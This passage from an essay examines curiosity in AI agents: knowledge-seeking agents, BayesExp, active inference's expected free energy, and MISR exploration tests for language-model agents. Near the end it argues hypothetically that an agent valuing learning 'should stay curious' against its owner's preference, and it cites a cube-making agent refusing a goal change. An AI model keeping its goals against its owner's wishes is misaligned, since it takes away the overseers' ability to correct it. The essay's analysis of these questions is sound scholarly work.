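The two versions would value the bolt agent's options differently. The lamp in the table is the one that lights at random, and both agents know that it does.

| Option | Expected surprise | Expected fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test of the steel | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
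| The same test again | 0 | 0 |
| The random lamp, every time | 1 bit | 0 |

The first agent would never test the steel, while the second would test it once and ignore the lamp. The second agent would also run the test that is right 90% of the time, because the expected drop in entropy is 0.36 bits. It would do so even though a "flawed" reading would raise the entropy from 0.72 to 0.89 bits and give it a negative reward.

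Orseau and colleagues show that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could not escape. A trapped agent would have little left to learn, so an agent that values only knowledge has a reason to protect itself. But it has no reason to make bolts. It will count the pebbles in the yard to learn whether their number is even, which gives it 1 bit of information, before it tests the steel.

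Aslanides and colleagues note that these agents are built like an ordinary reward-seeking agent of the same family, except for their utility functions. The agent that comes closest to following an epistemic standard does so because its designer wrote the standard into its goal, which it pursues by maximizing expected utility as usual. This construction doesn't imply that an agent with a different utility function is making a mistake.

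A designer who wants both bolts and exploration can have the agent alternate between the two goals. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp that normally pursues reward, but switches to seeking knowledge for a while whenever it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount. This threshold shrinks towards zero over time. In the long run, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible performance disappears, which is not generally true of AIXI. The designer still has to choose how quickly the threshold shrinks, and therefore how many bolts to give up for knowledge.

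### Information and preference in one formula

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of neuroscience, puts both goals into a single formula. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives the quantity by which an agent judges its plans, called *expected free energy*. Lower is better. With the sign reversed, it is

score of a plan = expected information gain + expected value of log p(o)

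The information gain is how much the agent's beliefs about future states change, on average, once it has made its observations. In the second term, o is what the agent will observe, and p is a probability distribution that gives high probabilities to the observations it wants. Like the later knowledge-seeking agent, an agent that used this formula correctly would gain nothing from a random lamp.

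The designer still sets the exchange rate between knowledge and bolts by choosing p, even though both terms in the formula are in the same units. Suppose the preferences give sound bolts a probability of 0.9 and no bolts a probability of 0.1. The difference between these outcomes is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. A perfect test of the steel provides 0.72 bits, so the agent would give up as much as 23 percentage points of its chance of getting sound bolts to learn whether the steel was sound, even if it had no use for the answer. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, it would give up at most 11 points.

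Supporters of the theory regard the information term as necessary. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls expected free energy a fairly universal objective function and connects it with established theories of how to design experiments and control machines. If the term followed from something true of every agent, the value of information would not depend entirely on what a designer chose to reward.

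The derivation is hard to assess because much depends on how one defines expected free energy at the start. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) begins with variational free energy, which a system reduces as it perceives. It defines expected free energy by a similar formula, but replaces the system's present beliefs with a prediction, and its model of the world with the steady state towards which the system is settling. Expected free energy is then an upper limit on how surprising the system's states are as it settles, and equals their surprise only at the end. One can therefore interpret the system as approximately minimizing expected free energy, but this doesn't show that it must do so, since surprise can fall for reasons other than a reduction in its upper limit. *A Concise Mathematical Description* leaves the formula's derivation and motivation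 outside its scope.

An engineer can use the formula without a derivation, but the information term is then an assumption, much like any other curiosity reward. A successful derivation would describe how certain systems behave, but showing that an agent without the term was at fault would need a further argument.

The term may not even produce curiosity in practice. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines the version of the formula that has most influenced systems built with neural networks. In one of its two experiments, the term rewards exploration as intended, but in the other it becomes strongly negative and maximizing it does not promote exploration. True expected information gain is never negative, so the term must be measuring something else there.

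A more modest reason to include the term is that a reward for information can make up for an agent's failure to consider conditional plans, just as the bonus for variety made up for short planning in the worm experiments. An agent that compares only fixed sequences of actions finds no value in a test. To the bolt agent, "test the steel, then use it" is worth no more than "use it", and "test it, then scrap it" is worth no more than "scrap it". The perfect test's value of 30 units comes from being able to plan to use the steel only if it passes. If an agent already considers such plans, adding the reward counts the useful part of the information twice.

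### Exploration by language-model agents

Language models that work as agents can explore without a hand-written curiosity reward. *MISR* (2024), a set of tests for such agents, includes two on gathering knowledge. Both put the agent in an unfamiliar computer system operated by typed commands. In the first, the agent gets a list of questions and must search the system for answers. In the second, it explores freely, knowing only that questions will follow afterward.

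The second test resembles the problem of information whose use nobody can foresee, but an agent need not be curious to do well at it. The agent knows that there will be questions, so even one that cared only about its score would explore in order to answer them. The tests measure an agent's ability to gather knowledge, which *MISR* treats as a requirement for reasoning about oneself and a possible component of seeking power, but not how much the agent would give up for that knowledge.

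Testing whether an agent matches its search effort to the value of the answer would require a penalty for searching. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each command and needs five commands to find a certain file. It should look for the file if the file answers a question worth 20 points, but not if the question is worth 3. An agent that searched equally hard in both cases would fail the test. It might be curious, or it might just habitually read everything, which would work well on tests with no penalty for reading.

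### Whether the drive would last

The experiments with planning depth suggest that designers gain less from building in curiosity as their agents improve. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might itself replace a curiosity drive with calculation. They compare valuing curiosity for itself to a chess grandmaster becoming fond of pawns. A grandmaster protects pawns when that helps to win, and affection for them would only get in the way. But a beginner who can't see three moves ahead might lose fewer games by being fond of pawns.

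How long an agent remains a beginner depends on its problems as well as its abilities. Eight steps of planning were enough for a grid of nine squares, but a real factory allows too many sequences of actions for any agent to consider them all. Even a very capable agent will therefore need shortcuts for deciding what to investigate. It could use a preference for novelty as one such shortcut, without valuing novelty for itself, and drop it wherever it had a better method.

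The titanium-cube maker refused to become curious because it judged the change by the goals it already had. An agent that *does* value learning for its own sake would likewise judge losing its curiosity by goals that include curiosity. Suppose it values each bit it learns as much as one bolt, and giving up its curiosity would bring it 50 more bolts a week but 80 fewer bits. It should stay curious, though its owner would prefer it to change. If it valued a bit at half a bolt, the 80 bits would be worth only 40 bolts to it, and it should give up its curiosity. So greater intelligence removes a curiosity drive only if the agent valued learning just as a means to other goals, or if it cares less about learning than about what it gives up by being curious.

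Seeing an agent explore doesn't show that it has built-in curiosity, because an agent that only calculates what is useful also has reason to explore. Ignoring the noisy television doesn't settle the question either, since the agent may be calculating what is useful, or it may love knowledge and realize that the screen offers none. The observer needs a question that the agent can answer but has no use for. When the gate diverts flawed steel to the scrapheap, the bolt agent has no use for testing the steel. If it would still give up 5 bolts for a test, it seems to want the knowledge for its own sake.

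It might instead distrust the gate, or have picked up a habit of testing from earlier work where testing helped. Psychologists had a similar problem explaining why animals explore. According to Singh and colleagues, hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar to look out of a window. An influential theory held that animals like such things only because they have learned to associate them with food or other basic needs. Most psychologists rejected this explanation of exploration, partly because a learned attraction fades unless the animal keeps getting the food, and the attraction of exploring does not.

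The same test could be run on an artificial agent that is still learning and trusts the gate, by offering it a long series of different questions whose answers are all useless to it:

| Why the agent looks | First offer | After many offers |
|---|---|---|
| It calculates what the answer is worth to its goal | Refuses | Refuses |
| It has learned that looking usually pays | Accepts | Refuses |
| It values learning for itself | Accepts | Accepts |

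If a system has stopped learning, researchers can't tell whether it seeks information out of habit or from a built-in drive by watching how long the behaviour lasts, because a habit would last as long as a drive. They would have to train similar systems with and without a reward for learning, and compare how they behave when an answer is useless.
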